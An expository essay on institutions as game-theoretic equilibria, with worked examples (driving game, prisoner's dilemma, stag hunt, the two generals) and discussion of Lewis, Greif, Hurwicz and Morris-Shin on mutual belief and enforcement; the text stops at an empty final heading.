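# Institutions as game equilibria: does a formal rule need mutual belief to be an institution?

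## Rules, games and the question of what an institution is

In economics, political science and philosophy, an institution is a lasting arrangement that orders how people deal with one another. Standard examples include money, marriage, private property, courts, parliaments and the custom of driving on one side of the road. Scholars agree on most of the examples but not on what kind of thing an institution is. Wallis (2019), an economic historian, writes that institutional economics has never settled on a definition.

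The disagreement shows most clearly in a law that has lapsed in practice but not on paper. Hindriks and Guala (2014), in *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, give the example of a French law that forbade women to wear trousers. By their account, the law dated from 1799, nobody had tried to implement it for a long time, and ten ministers proposed its repeal in May 2010. Suppose that in 2009 no woman in France expected the police to stop her for wearing trousers, and no police officer expected to stop one. Was the ban an institution? Someone who thinks institutions are rules has a reason to say yes. Someone who thinks they are patterns of conduct that people keep up because they expect others to do the same will say no.

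The answer affects what a reformer should try to change. The economic historian Douglass North (1993) argued in his Nobel lecture that institutions form the incentive structure of a society and so underlie its economic performance. A government that wants better institutions should redraft its laws if institutions are texts. But if they are expectations about conduct, a new statute helps only so far as it changes what people expect of the police, the judges and each other. Greif and Kingston (2011), in *Institutions*, argue that corrupt political systems suffer from certain regularities of behaviour, not a shortage of rules against corruption.

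Researchers face the same choice when they pick a dataset. Hodgson (2025), in *Formal and informal institutions*, re-examined economist Claudia Williamson's 2009 study of 38 countries. Williamson had scored the strength of formal institutions by constitutional features such as judicial independence and constitutional review, and the scores had almost no correlation with income per head. The Nordic countries and the Netherlands scored low, roughly level with Nigeria, while Zimbabwe, Uganda and Pakistan scored among the highest. Hodgson kept the countries and the income figures but substituted an index of the rule of law, which records perceptions of how far people abide by the rules and how well the courts, the police and contract enforcement work. The correlation with income was now strongly positive. The comparison doesn't isolate the difference between texts and conduct, because the index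 also covers much more of the law than Williamson's measure did, and rich countries may be able to afford better courts. Still, Zimbabwe ranks at opposite ends of the two measures, so a researcher has to decide which one measures institutions.

### The driving game

Much of the debate uses the language of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, someone who wants to kick a rock down a hill need only consider its weight, the slope and the like, but someone who wants to kick a person down the hill has to consider what that person expects and how he or she will react.

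A game has players, each with a set of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan for every situation in which the player might have to move. Each combination of strategies leads to an outcome, and a payoff is a number for how much a player values that outcome. In the driving game, two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each must keep left or right. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and collide otherwise. The first number in each cell is driver A's payoff, and the second is driver B's.

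| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff available, given what the others do. If B keeps right, A's best response is to keep right as well. A Nash equilibrium, which takes its name from the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so that no player gains by departing alone. In symbols, the strategies s\* form a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy sᵢ open to that player,

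uᵢ(sᵢ\*, s₋ᵢ\*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ\*),

where uᵢ is the player's payoff and s₋ᵢ\* stands for the strategies of everyone else. "Both keep left" passes this test, and so does "both keep right". The game therefore has multiple equilibria, and nothing in the payoffs favours one of these two over the other. (There is a third, in which each driver tosses a coin. It gives each of them an average payoff of only one half, and the slightest tilt in expectations upsets it.)

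A driver's best choice depends entirely on what the driver expects others to do. Suppose A thinks that a share p of oncoming drivers will keep right. The expected payoff is then p for keeping right and 1 − p for keeping left, so keeping right is better whenever p is more than one half. Once most drivers expect most others to keep right, they have a reason to keep right themselves, and by doing so they confirm the expectation.

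A legislature could write some rules that would not get this kind of support. Greif and Kingston imagine a rule under which women drive on the right and men on the left. In the simple game above, once one sex is in the majority on the road, drivers of the other sex do better by switching to the majority's side, so the rule collapses even if everyone at first intended to follow it.

The driving game is a coordination game, in which the players mainly need to match their choices and have little or no conflict over the result. Hodgson (2006), in *What Are Institutions?*, follows the economist Andrew Schotter in noting that at equilibrium in such games, no player wishes to change strategy and each also wants the others to keep theirs. A British visitor to France may prefer driving on the left, but will drive on the right and hope that the French keep doing so.

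### Conflict, repetition and credible threats

Many institutions have to deal with people whose interests clash. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma. For example, two traders who exchange goods at a distance can each send what they promised or cheat by sending rubbish.

| | B is honest | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A is honest** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A cheats** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B is honest, A gets 3 by cheating and 2 by honesty. If B cheats, A gets 0 by cheating and −1 by honesty. Cheating is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to cheat and get 0, although both would prefer the outcome in which both are honest. Unlike a driver's best choice on the road, a trader's best choice does not depend on expectations about the other, so even a trader who is certain of the other's honesty does better by cheating.

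Repetition can change this. In a repeated game, the same players meet again and again, so a player's move can depend on what happened before. Shepsle (2005), in *Rational Choice Institutionalism*, counts repeat play as one of three important solutions to such problems, along with leadership and private rewards for contributors. Suppose each trader follows the plan "be honest until someone cheats, and cheat ever after". Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a trader gives to the next round's payoff compared with this round's. Staying honest forever is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ), while a trader who cheats gets 3 now and nothing afterwards. Honesty is therefore a best response when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, which means δ must be at least one third.

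The result holds only if each trader can find out that the other has cheated and there is no round that both know to be the last. If there were such a round, both would cheat in it, which would remove the reason for honesty in the round before, and so on back to the start. Even when these conditions hold, cooperation is not certain, because "always cheat" remains an equilibrium of the repeated game however much the traders care about the future. Here too there are several equilibria, and the payoffs do not determine which one the traders play.

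Threats raise a further difficulty, as a game between a potential thief and an owner shows. The thief gets 0 by staying honest, 1 from a theft that goes unpunished and −1 from one that the owner punishes. The owner gets 2 if there is no theft, 1 after letting a theft pass and 0 after going to the trouble of punishing one. "Stay honest" and "punish any theft" together form a Nash equilibrium, because the thief would do worse by stealing and the owner loses nothing by planning to punish a theft that never happens. But if a theft did happen, the owner would do better to let it pass, so a thief who foresees this will steal.

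Game theorists rule out such empty threats by requiring subgame perfection, a condition that Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, according to Econlib. A subgame is what remains of a game from some point onward, and the players' strategies must form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The owner's threat doesn't meet this condition, but the traders' threat does, because once both expect cheating from then on, each one's best response is to cheat.

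Thomas Hobbes's remedy for broken promises was a government that punishes whoever breaks them. For this remedy to satisfy subgame perfection, the government's officers must want to punish when the time comes. Greif and Kingston hold that an account of an institution has to explain whether they would, treating the police and judges as players. A pattern of behaviour is self-enforcing if the players' own incentives sustain it, including those of the people who punish violations.

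### Formal rules, informal rules and organisations

A formal rule is one that an authority has stated explicitly, such as a statute, a constitution or a legislature's standing order. Informal rules, such as customs and manners, need no such statement. North (1991), in *Institutions*, popularized the distinction, listing constitutions, laws and property rights as formal and taboos, customs, traditions and codes of conduct as informal.

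Writers distinguish formal from informal rules in different ways. In a 2002 letter to Hodgson, North based the distinction on who enforces the rule: courts enforce formal rules, while one's peers usually enforce informal ones. Hodgson's 2025 paper defines a formal rule more precisely as one that a legal system enforces or could enforce. It rejects writing as a criterion because whole books of etiquette are not part of the law. The political scientists Gretchen Helmke and Steven Levitsky also count the official rules of companies and parties as formal. Their broader definition is more useful for deciding what an institution is, because some of the most instructive cases are rules that a body makes for itself. For example, the US Senate's standing rules prescribe how senators may amend them, but Shepsle (2016) points out in *The Rules of the Game* that a determined majority can depart from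 them.

A formal rule may not need policing, and it may not be effective. Keeping to one side of the road is a legal duty in most countries, but drivers would mostly do it anyway. The trouser ban was a formal rule on any of these definitions, but whether it was also an institution remains open. Usage varies even within one author's work. Hodgson wrote in 2006 that ignored laws are not rules at all, while the 2025 paper mentions formal rules that people often ignore.

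North compared institutions to the rules of a team sport and organisations, such as firms, parties and trade unions, to the teams. Many readers took this to mean that an organisation cannot be an institution. Hodgson objects that organisations are a special kind of institution, because each has its own rules about who belongs to it, who is in charge and who answers to whom. In their correspondence North largely agreed, and explained that he treated organisations as players to simplify the study of whole economies. Hodgson compares this to the way a mathematician treats a satellite as a single point when calculating its path. The simplification can work in a model of theft, where a police force appears as one player, but a model that explains why anyone expects the police to act has to include the individual officers and their reasons for obeying orders.

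### Four answers

The most widely cited answer is that institutions are rules, as in North's phrase "the rules of the game in a society". Theorists who hold this view generally treat the content of a rule and its enforcement as separate subjects, though some, like Hodgson, do not count a law as a rule if it has never become customary.

A closely related answer is that institutions are a given part of the situation in which people choose. Shepsle expresses this idea using a game form, which includes the players, their possible moves, their information and the outcomes that follow, but not the players' preferences. The analyst takes the game form as fixed, adds preferences and works out what people will do. Shepsle reads North this way too, so the first two answers often go together.

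Schotter, the political scientist Randall Calvert and the economic historian Avner Greif take institutions to be equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour that last because each person expects the others to follow them and so does best by following them too. On this view, a written law matters through the expectations it creates, and a law that creates none is not an institution. Hindriks traces this family of theories to the philosopher David Lewis, whose book on convention appeared in 1969.

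The last answer combines rules with equilibria. Hindriks and Guala define an institution as an equilibrium that the players themselves represent as rules. These rules help them coordinate through a shared signal, as drivers do with a traffic light (a "correlated equilibrium"). This definition excludes a text that nobody follows and a regularity that the people involved cannot express in words or other symbols.

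## Institutions as equilibria of behaviour

The equilibrium view began as a theory of convention. In the eighteenth century David Hume described two men in a rowing boat who fall into a common stroke without promising each other anything. Each keeps time because he expects the other to, and they would get nowhere if they rowed out of time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) credits Hume with the first systematic analysis of convention. Hume also applied the idea to property, promising and government. Philosophers did little with it for the next two centuries, until David Lewis restated it in terms of game theory.

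### From conventions to institutions

In *Convention*, Lewis (1969) started with recurring situations in which members of a population want to coordinate their actions. On his first definition, a regularity in their behaviour is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform provided that the others do. For example, local telephone calls in his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, used to be cut off without warning after three minutes, and residents fell into the practice of having the original caller ring back while the other person waited. It would have worked almost as well if the recipient, or the older of the two, had always rung back. Lewis's refined definition, which Smit quotes, also requires such an alternative, meaning another regularity that people would have wanted to follow if nearly everyone else had followed it.

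An explicit rule can start a convention that people's expectations of one another then sustain. Lewis imagined four campers who agree to look for firewood in four different directions. Years later they have forgotten the agreement, and a newcomer who was never part of it has replaced one of them. Each still goes in his usual direction because he expects the others to go in theirs and wants to search where no one else is searching.

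Lewis also thought that legal enforcement made no important difference to which side people drive on. The highway patrol gives American drivers a second reason to keep right, but if he expected oncoming drivers to keep left, he would keep left too, even with the patrol there. A penalty is superfluous when it supports the convention, and when it opposes the convention it matters less than the danger of a collision.

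That argument works for driving because nobody gains by driving on the other side. It does not carry over to theft or unpaid debts, and Lewis did not claim that it did. His definition excludes even a dress code if many guests hope to sneer at a few others who turn up in the wrong clothes. He also declined to define property as whatever a convention reserves for someone's use, because a legal owner can call the police to remove a squatter.

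Most of the institutions that interest economists involve conflicts of this kind. Schotter (1981), in *The Economic Theory of Social Institutions*, extended the approach to them, with examples including money, property rights, pricing among oligopolists and the conventions of war. He regarded institutions as regularities of behaviour that people tacitly create to solve recurrent problems. Hindriks and Guala report that he thought equilibria described these regularities best, because people are unlikely to keep doing something if some of them would gain by stopping. Schotter also made enforcement part of the definition, so a regularity must be either self-policed or policed by an external authority. The second option does not explain the authority's own conduct.

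Randall Calvert went further in 1995, arguing that "institution" is just a name for parts of certain equilibria, not for something separate from people's behaviour and expectations. That a committee chair has authority, for example, means that the members expect one another to give way to the chair, and that each, expecting this, does best to give way. If Calvert is right, it is misleading to ask how institutions affect behaviour, as though these were two things, but one can still ask how the conduct people expect from judges affects the conduct of debtors.

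### Given to each person, produced by all

An institution can consist only of behaviour even though most people experience it as something outside them that they have to put up with. Paper money is an example. A shopkeeper accepts a banknote because she expects her suppliers to accept it from her, and they accept it because they expect the same of the people they pay. Each time someone takes a note, everyone who sees it has a little more evidence that people take notes, and so more reason to take the next one. Lewis used a line from a song, "we're here because we're here because we're here", to describe how expectations lead to behaviour that confirms them.

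This loop consists entirely of the players' actions and expectations. The paper and ink of a banknote don't give the shopkeeper a reason to part with her goods. The law may add one, for instance by making a debt unenforceable if the creditor refuses legal tender. But that reason depends on what she expects judges to do, so the judges' conduct becomes part of the loop. Money is behaviour-dependent in the sense that it exists only as long as people act, and expect others to act, in a certain way. If all the shopkeepers in a country became convinced that nobody would take banknotes any more, each would refuse them, which would make their belief true.

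But a single shopkeeper can't bring this about. She has to take everyone else's expectations as given, even though her own conduct plays a small part in sustaining them. This idea is central to Greif's definition in *Institutions and the Path to the Modern Economy* (2006). He defines an institution as a system of rules, beliefs, norms and organisations that together generate a regularity of behaviour. These elements are man-made and nonphysical, and each is beyond the control of the individuals whose behaviour it influences.

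People learn from rules what conduct others expect of them, and their beliefs and norms motivate them to behave that way. Greif uses "norms" to mean standards that people have absorbed into their consciences. Organisations such as courts spread the rules and make certain beliefs possible, since nobody could expect legal punishment in a country without courts or police. In Greif's analysis, a court is one component of the institution that secures property, and it is also an institution itself with respect to the conduct of its own judges and clerks.

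By this definition, a legal rule that has no influence on behaviour, such as the trouser ban, is not part of any institution. An institution also doesn't have to be beneficial. Greif's examples include corruption, which has understood rules about how much to pay, how to pay it and what the bribe buys. Officials believe the police and courts will respond so weakly that taking bribes is worthwhile, and citizens believe paying is the cheapest way to get what they need.

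Some of the most important beliefs are about things that never happen. If people are certain that the police will arrest thieves, and this deters all theft, there will be no arrests to observe. An outsider would see that nobody steals, but would need other evidence to tell whether fear of arrest or something else was the reason.

Greif's definition is wider than Lewis's in that it allows for institutions, or at least parts of them, that don't rest on the loop of mutual expectations just described. In early medieval Europe, Greif notes, people avoided clearing forests because they believed that gods lived there and would retaliate. A peasant who shared this belief had a reason to leave the trees alone whatever he expected his neighbours to do. Formal rules backed by penalties are different, because the motive to follow them depends on what other people will do.

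### Cooperation between two players and among many

In one model, much can depend on which players hold which expectations. The model uses a prisoner's dilemma like that of the two traders, except that players get 1 each instead of nothing if both defect.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose first that the same two players meet in every round and follow the traders' plan, cooperating until someone defects and defecting ever after. Permanent cooperation is again worth 2/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor, or weight on the next round's payoff. A player who defects gets 3 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is therefore a best response when

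2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), that is, when δ ≥ 1/2.

The same result follows from comparing gains with losses. Defection brings 1 extra today and costs 1 in each later round, and the stream of later losses is worth δ/(1 − δ). The gain is not worth having if δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1. (The traders needed a discount factor of only one third because mutual cheating left them with nothing, which made the punishment harsher.)

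Now suppose that there are N players, an even number, who pair off at random in every round. They recognise each other and remember how each partner has treated them, but they know nothing about what happens in other pairs. Each player cooperates with a given partner until that partner defects, and from then on defects whenever the two meet. Someone who cheats Anna still gains 1 today. Anna will punish him, but the chance of meeting her in any later round is only 1/(N − 1), so his expected loss per round shrinks to 1/(N − 1). Cooperation now requires

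δ/(1 − δ) ≥ N − 1.

With δ = 0.9 the left side equals 9, so cooperation fails once there are more than 10 players. The players are no greedier or less patient than in a smaller group, but a cheat rarely meets the same victim again.

Suppose instead that everyone hears about every defection and all players respond to the cheat as the victim does. The cheat then loses 1 in every later round, whoever the partner is, so the condition is again δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, regardless of group size. The lowest discount factors that sustain cooperation are as follows.

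| Players | Only the victim punishes | Everyone punishes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.5 |

Players whom the cheat has never harmed also have a reason to join in the punishment, because once everyone expects the cheat to defect from now on, a partner gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. But the players must be able to tell punishment from cheating, or each punisher would become the next target. Their strategies must also include a response to a growing number of cheats, because a good reputation is worth less when there are fewer honest partners to meet. With δ = 0.9, honest players still gain by cooperating among themselves as long as at least one in nine of their possible partners is honest. With δ at exactly 1/2, a single cheat would end cooperation for everybody.

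The large group does better only because news spreads. For everyone to hear, someone has to pass on the news, and other people have to listen and believe it. Telling others takes time and doesn't undo the victim's loss. A cheat may also accuse the victim first. Calvert argues that players therefore communicate for reasons, just as they cooperate or punish for reasons, so communication is part of the equilibrium and hence of the institution. In one possible arrangement, all players report after every match and the group treats silence as cheating. An account that mentioned only the rule "cooperate with people in good standing" would leave out the communication that makes the rule work in a large group.

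The news doesn't have to reach everyone. In a group of 100 with δ = 0.9, the expected loss from cheating once outweighs the gain if at least 11 of the other 99 players, including the victim, know about it and punish it. In a small enough group of patient players, cooperation could survive even without any news, if victims cheated everyone they met afterwards, so that defection spread. But then one cheat, or one honest mistake, could end cooperation throughout the group. Greif argues that the Maghribi traders of the medieval Mediterranean relied on shared information instead.

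A group can also leave monitoring to specialists. Kessinger and Plotkin (2024), in *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation*, study a central body that monitors people's conduct and broadcasts their reputations, funded by a compulsory contribution from each member. Members then don't have to report on one another, but this raises the question of what keeps the central body honest.

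### Who guards the guardians?

In the model above, the punisher loses nothing by punishing a cheat. Police work is different, because making an arrest takes effort and accepting a bribe can pay better. If the police need supervisors to keep them honest, the supervisors may need supervisors too, and so on without end. Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), is about this regress.

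Hurwicz distinguished between the legal game, in which people choose only among permitted moves, and the true game, which also includes the illegal moves open to them. At an auction the legal moves are bids, while the true game also includes threatening the other bidders or stealing the painting. When Hurwicz denied that Nash equilibria are self-enforcing, he meant equilibria of the legal game. Even if no bidder could gain by changing a bid, someone might still gain by stealing. Calvert and Greif mean equilibria of the true game, which includes the moves of a judge who might take a bribe, so Hurwicz's disagreement with their equilibrium view is mostly verbal. His warning still matters in practice, because an analyst who leaves out the illegal moves will call arrangements self-enforcing when they are not.

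Hurwicz considered a strict test of successful enforcement, under which every illegal strategy would have to be worse than some legal one whatever the other players did. He thought this too demanding, since a normally law-abiding person may see no advantage in obeying the law when everyone else is breaking it. Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, suggests a test based on "curb sets" instead. A set of strategies is a curb set if, when players expect the others to stay inside it, all their own best responses are inside it too. Under this test, enforcement depends on expectations, and either legal conduct or general lawbreaking could pass in the same country if people expected it.

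The regress need not be endless, because the people at the top of the chain can answer to people further down. In Hurwicz's example, one guard watches the treasure, a second watches the first, a third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. Similarly, the police watch the citizens, but the citizens can vote out the officials who supervise the police. Hurwicz also thought that some officials have ethical standards that rule out corruption, though he did not rely on them. He described officials who set up a sting against an agency whose members were taking bribes and passing a share to their supervisors. These officials were not elected, but the sting advanced their careers, and many of them had higher ambitions.

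The circle of guards shows that honest enforcement can be self-enforcing, but not that it will happen. Hurwicz assumed that watching is effective. Three guards who expect each other to look away might divide the treasure. This is consistent with an equilibrium account, in which honest and corrupt police forces are different equilibria, but the account must still explain what makes the honest one possible.

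Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2024), in *The social leverage effect*, offer an explanation based on reputation. They begin with villages in rural Japan that shared a forest. Every household was tempted to take too much, and it was hard to see who did. The villages hired detectives to catch and fine offenders. A detective could take bribes or impose unfair fines, but people were likely to notice, and the detective would then lose a hard-earned reputation. Hiring detectives thus replaced the problem of overuse, which reputation could not solve, with the problem of keeping the detectives honest, which it could.

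In each round of the formal model, long-lived actors face one of two choices. Some meet a stranger who may trust them and, if trusted, can either repay the trust at a cost of c₁ or cheat. The others can pay a smaller amount, c₂, into an institution that uses the money to detect and punish cheats. Contributors get no direct benefit, but other people may see them contribute. Those people then have reason to trust them, because anyone patient enough to pay now for a good reputation later is also fairly likely to repay trust.

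Without the institution, even in the most favourable case, an actor repays trust only if

δ ≥ c₁/(p₁qr),

where p₁ is the chance that others observe the act, q is the chance that a round brings a meeting with a stranger, and r is the value of being trusted. The right side measures how hard cooperation is. Once it reaches 1, nobody cooperates, since δ is always below 1. Lie-Panis and colleagues then computed cases in which contributing cost a third as much as repaying trust and was three times as likely to be seen. When the institution turned each unit of contributions into three units of incentives, some cooperation survived even at difficulties above 3. When it produced only a third of a unit, it made hardly any difference. The efficient institution also needed a patient population, because impatient people did not pay in.

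So ordinary concern for reputation can end the regress without an incorruptible guardian at the top. The model assumes, however, that supporting the institution requires less sacrifice and is more visible than the conduct the institution is meant to encourage. People in the model can also only contribute or free-ride. They cannot turn the institution's penalties against an innocent person for private gain, a possibility that Lie-Panis and colleagues leave to later research. The model therefore explains a village detective's honesty better than it would explain a secret police officer's, since few people see the officer's work and the victims may be afraid to complain.

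### Too many equilibria

A common objection to the equilibrium view is that it permits too much. According to the folk theorem for repeated games, under fairly broad conditions, almost any feasible division of payoffs can arise in equilibrium if players are patient enough and can observe one another's moves. Each player must get more on average than the others could hold that player down to.

In the game between two fixed partners, that minimum is 1 per round. Suppose that A and B cooperate for four rounds out of five, and that in the fifth A defects while B cooperates. If either departs from this pattern, both defect for ever. A receives 2.2 per round on average and B only 1.6. With δ = 0.9 neither can gain by departing, because even B does better by keeping to the pattern than by triggering permanent defection. The same game has equilibria in which the partners treat each other equally,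 in which B exploits A, and in which they never cooperate. A theorist could call any of these an institution after seeing it, without having predicted it.

Greif accepts that explaining institutions through beliefs is risky, because nobody can observe beliefs directly and a scholar could invent them to fit any outcome. He therefore combines game theory with history. Game theory narrows the possible beliefs, because a shared belief about how people will behave can last only if they have reason to behave that way. Historical evidence then has to show which of the remaining beliefs people actually held.

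*Endogenous Institutions and Game-theoretic Analysis*, a chapter of Greif's book, points out that players, like the theorist, cannot work out from the payoffs which equilibrium is being played, so they can't decide what to do by reasoning alone. In Greif's view, people learn what to expect of each other from shared social rules, which they pick up from parents, priests, laws and customs. They then act on those expectations, and their behaviour confirms the rules.

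The chapter supports this with a result by the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. In their model, players begin a repeated game with their own guesses about one another's strategies and revise them as they play. They don't need to believe that the others are rational. If their initial guesses give some probability to what will actually happen, they eventually learn to predict each other and play a Nash equilibrium or something very close to it. People who grew up with the same rules are more likely to start with suitable guesses. The result does not determine which equilibrium they will reach, so the content of the rules still has to come from history.

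Greif's reply means giving up on deducing a society's institutions from its resources and technology. It also means that historians need evidence of what people expected that is independent of the behaviour to be explained, such as letters, contracts or records of disputes. Without it, saying that people held a belief only restates what they did.

Even so, some of the theory's conclusions do not depend on which equilibrium people have reached. With a discount factor of 0.9, a community of a thousand traders cannot sustain cooperation if traders punish only those who have cheated them. If such a community traded honestly without courts, a historian has reason to look for how news of cheating spread, and for evidence that people stopped dealing with cheats who had never harmed them.

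## What mutual belief requires

Someone who "believes in" a rule may believe that it exists, that other people will follow it, that someone will punish those who break it, or that it is legitimate, meaning that its makers had the right to make it and people ought to obey it. A person can hold any of these four beliefs without the others. *Endogenous Institutions and Game-theoretic Analysis* gives the example of new drivers, who know the speed limit but stop obeying it once they see how fast experienced drivers go. The residents of an occupied town may stay indoors after curfew because they expect the soldiers to shoot, while thinking that the army has no right to be there.

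The equilibrium account needs only the beliefs about compliance and punishment, because a player's best response depends on what others will do, including whether they will punish. Distinguishing the two is still useful, because a motorist can expect everyone else to speed and also expect a fine if she speeds.

Knowing that a rule exists is neither enough, as the speed limit shows, nor strictly necessary. A tourist may stand on the right of an escalator because everyone else does, without knowing there is a rule. Greif calls a rule that everyone knows a "social rule" and reserves "institutionalized" for rules that people commonly believe others will follow.

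Legitimacy is harder to set aside, since rulers have gone to great trouble to get it. William the Conqueror's half-brother ordered the Bayeux Tapestry, which Greif says opens with Edward the Confessor bestowing the kingdom on William. Greif argues that a decree can establish an institution only if enough of the people it addresses believe that the others will follow it. They judge this partly by the issuer's record, so each decree that people obey makes them readier to expect obedience to the next. Legitimacy in this sense is evidence of how others will act. It can also work on the conscience, so that a believer feels guilty about disobeying even if nobody finds out, which a game theorist would represent as a change in payoffs. Neither effect makes belief in legitimacy a separate requirement. A soldier who privately considers the king a usurper will still march if he expects the rest of the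 army to march and to shoot deserters.

### How much confidence is enough

Expectations come in degrees, and the stag hunt game shows why the degree matters. Two hunters can catch a stag together, which is worth 4 to each. Either can instead hunt hares alone, which is worth 3 whatever the other does. A hunter who hunts the stag alone gets nothing.

| | B joins | B hunts alone |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
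| **A hunts alone** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both joining is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting alone. If A thinks B will join with probability p, joining is worth 4p to A on average and hunting alone is worth 3. Joining therefore pays only if

4p ≥ 3, that is, p ≥ 3/4.

Suppose the hunters start with a confidence of 0.5 in each other and a chief decrees that everyone must join the stag hunt. If the decree raises their confidence to 0.7, joining is worth 2.8 and they go on hunting alone. If it raises their confidence to 0.8, joining is worth 3.2 and both join. The rise from 0.5 to 0.7 is twice as large as the rise from 0.7 to 0.8, but it has no effect on behaviour. A historian with only a record of the hunts would wrongly conclude that the weaker decree had not changed people's beliefs.

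Expected punishment lowers the threshold. If hunting alone brings a fine of 2, and the hunters think there is an even chance that someone will collect it, hunting alone is worth 3 − 1 = 2. Joining is then the better choice at any confidence above one half, so the decree that raised confidence only to 0.7 now succeeds. Belief in enforcement can make up for weak belief in compliance. But if the hunters expect nobody to collect the fine, the threshold stays at 3/4.

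Larger groups can need far more confidence. Suppose the stag escapes unless all ten hunters turn up, and each hunter believes that each of the other nine will come with independent probability p. The chance that all nine come is then p⁹, which reaches 3/4 only when p is about 0.97. Many institutions need less confidence because they still work when a few people don't conform. The required confidence depends on the payoffs and on how many people have to conform, so there is no single threshold at which a rule becomes an institution.

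### How many layers of belief?

Each hunter needs a reason to be confident that the other will join. If A thinks that B reasons as A does, A will expect B to join only if A thinks B is at least 75% confident that A will join. B's confidence depends in turn on how confident B thinks A is, and so on. Lewis included this whole series in his account of convention as common knowledge: everyone knows that people conform, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Game theorists long assumed that Nash equilibrium needed something similar.

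Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) observe in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* that if all players are rational, know their own payoffs and know what the others will do, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, however many players there are. This follows from the definition, which requires only that each player choose a best response to what the others actually do. No player has to know that the others know anything, or even that they are rational.

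In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, two players, Rowena and Colin, each get 2 if both choose C, 1 if both choose D, and nothing if their choices differ. Rowena is certain that Colin will choose D, and Colin is certain that she will, so both choose D, which is an equilibrium. Yet Rowena thinks there is an even chance that Colin is quite unsure what she will do and is choosing D irrationally. The equilibrium rests on the players' accurate expectations about each other's choices, even though Rowena is unsure what Colin expects.

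The requirements are stronger when players are uncertain about one another's actions. Aumann and Brandenburger call a player's probabilities for what the others will do a conjecture. With two players, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know each other's conjectures and know that both are rational. Again, neither needs to know that the other knows these things. With three or more players, the conjectures must be common knowledge, and the players must also have a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because their information differs.

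With a third player, everyone can be rational, know one another's conjectures and agree on how likely each player is to make each choice, yet the result may not be a Nash equilibrium. Suppose Rowena and Colin each show heads or tails; she wins if the coins match and he wins if they don't. Matt can bet on a match, which pays him 3 if he is right and nothing otherwise, or take a sure 2. In equilibrium, Rowena and Colin each show heads half the time, independently, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt should decline it. But Matt may think that each coin is equally likely to show either side and also that the coins will match three times in four. The bet is then worth 2.25 to him, so he takes it, which he would not do in equilibrium.

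These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and players can also reach an equilibrium by accident while knowing very little. For institutions in which people's conduct is fairly definite, such as driving on the right or accepting banknotes, accurate expectations of what others will do are enough to keep the practice going.

Starting a practice is different, particularly when people have to act together on news that only some of them have. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that a long but finite chain of "I know that you know that I know" can have very different results from common knowledge. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, retell the problem with two generals on separate hills. They win if both attack an unprepared enemy and lose if the enemy is ready or only one attacks. The first general learns whether the enemy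 is ready. If it isn't, he sends a messenger to the second, who sends back a confirmation. The first confirms that in turn, and so on until a messenger gets lost.

Suppose that the enemy is ready with probability 0.1, each message gets lost with probability 0.01, each general gains 1 from a victory, and a general who takes part in a failed attack loses 10. A general should then attack only if he is at least 10/11, or about 91%, sure of success. If the second general hears nothing, he thinks it about 92% likely that the enemy is ready, so he doesn't attack. If the first general has sent his message and received no confirmation, there is a 50.25% chance that his message got lost and a 49.75% chance that the reply did. The second general won't attack if the message got lost, so the first general's chance of success is less than 50%, and he doesn't attack either. If the second general has received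 one message but no answer to his confirmation, he faces the same odds and doesn't attack. The argument repeats at every step, so neither general ever attacks, however many messages get through.

The confirmations prevent the attack. If the generals had agreed on a single message with no reply, the first would be 99% sure that it had arrived, and the second, on receiving it, would know that the first was going to attack, so both would attack. With confirmations, the last one always fails to arrive, and the general waiting for it faces roughly even odds that the message lost was their own or the reply.

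Morris and Shin express the requirement as common p-belief, which means that everyone believes something with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. In games with finitely many players and actions, common p-belief with p close enough to 1 allows people to coordinate almost as well as common knowledge would. People don't have to reason through each level of belief. In the stag hunt, both hunters can adopt the plan "join if you hear the horn" as long as anyone who hears it is at least 75% sure that the partner has heard it.

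This is why publicity matters more than the spread of information alone. If the chief whispers the decree to each hunter separately, each may learn what the chief wants and still doubt that the other has heard. The political scientist Michael Chwe explained public rituals in a similar way, since people who attend a ceremony see what happens and also see the others seeing it. Greif's chapter cites Chwe for the idea that even circular seating, from Native American councils to the US Congress, helps to make decisions common knowledge. Announcing a law publicly can also make it common knowledge.

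Morris and Shin describe a game in which people choose from a continuous range of actions, want to match one another, and would all gain if the shared action suited the circumstances. The players can adjust together if the circumstances are common knowledge. But if they have only common p-belief, however close p is to 1, the only equilibrium is to take the same action whatever the circumstances. Such a group could keep a convention that almost everyone recognised as outdated.

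### Norms that most people privately reject

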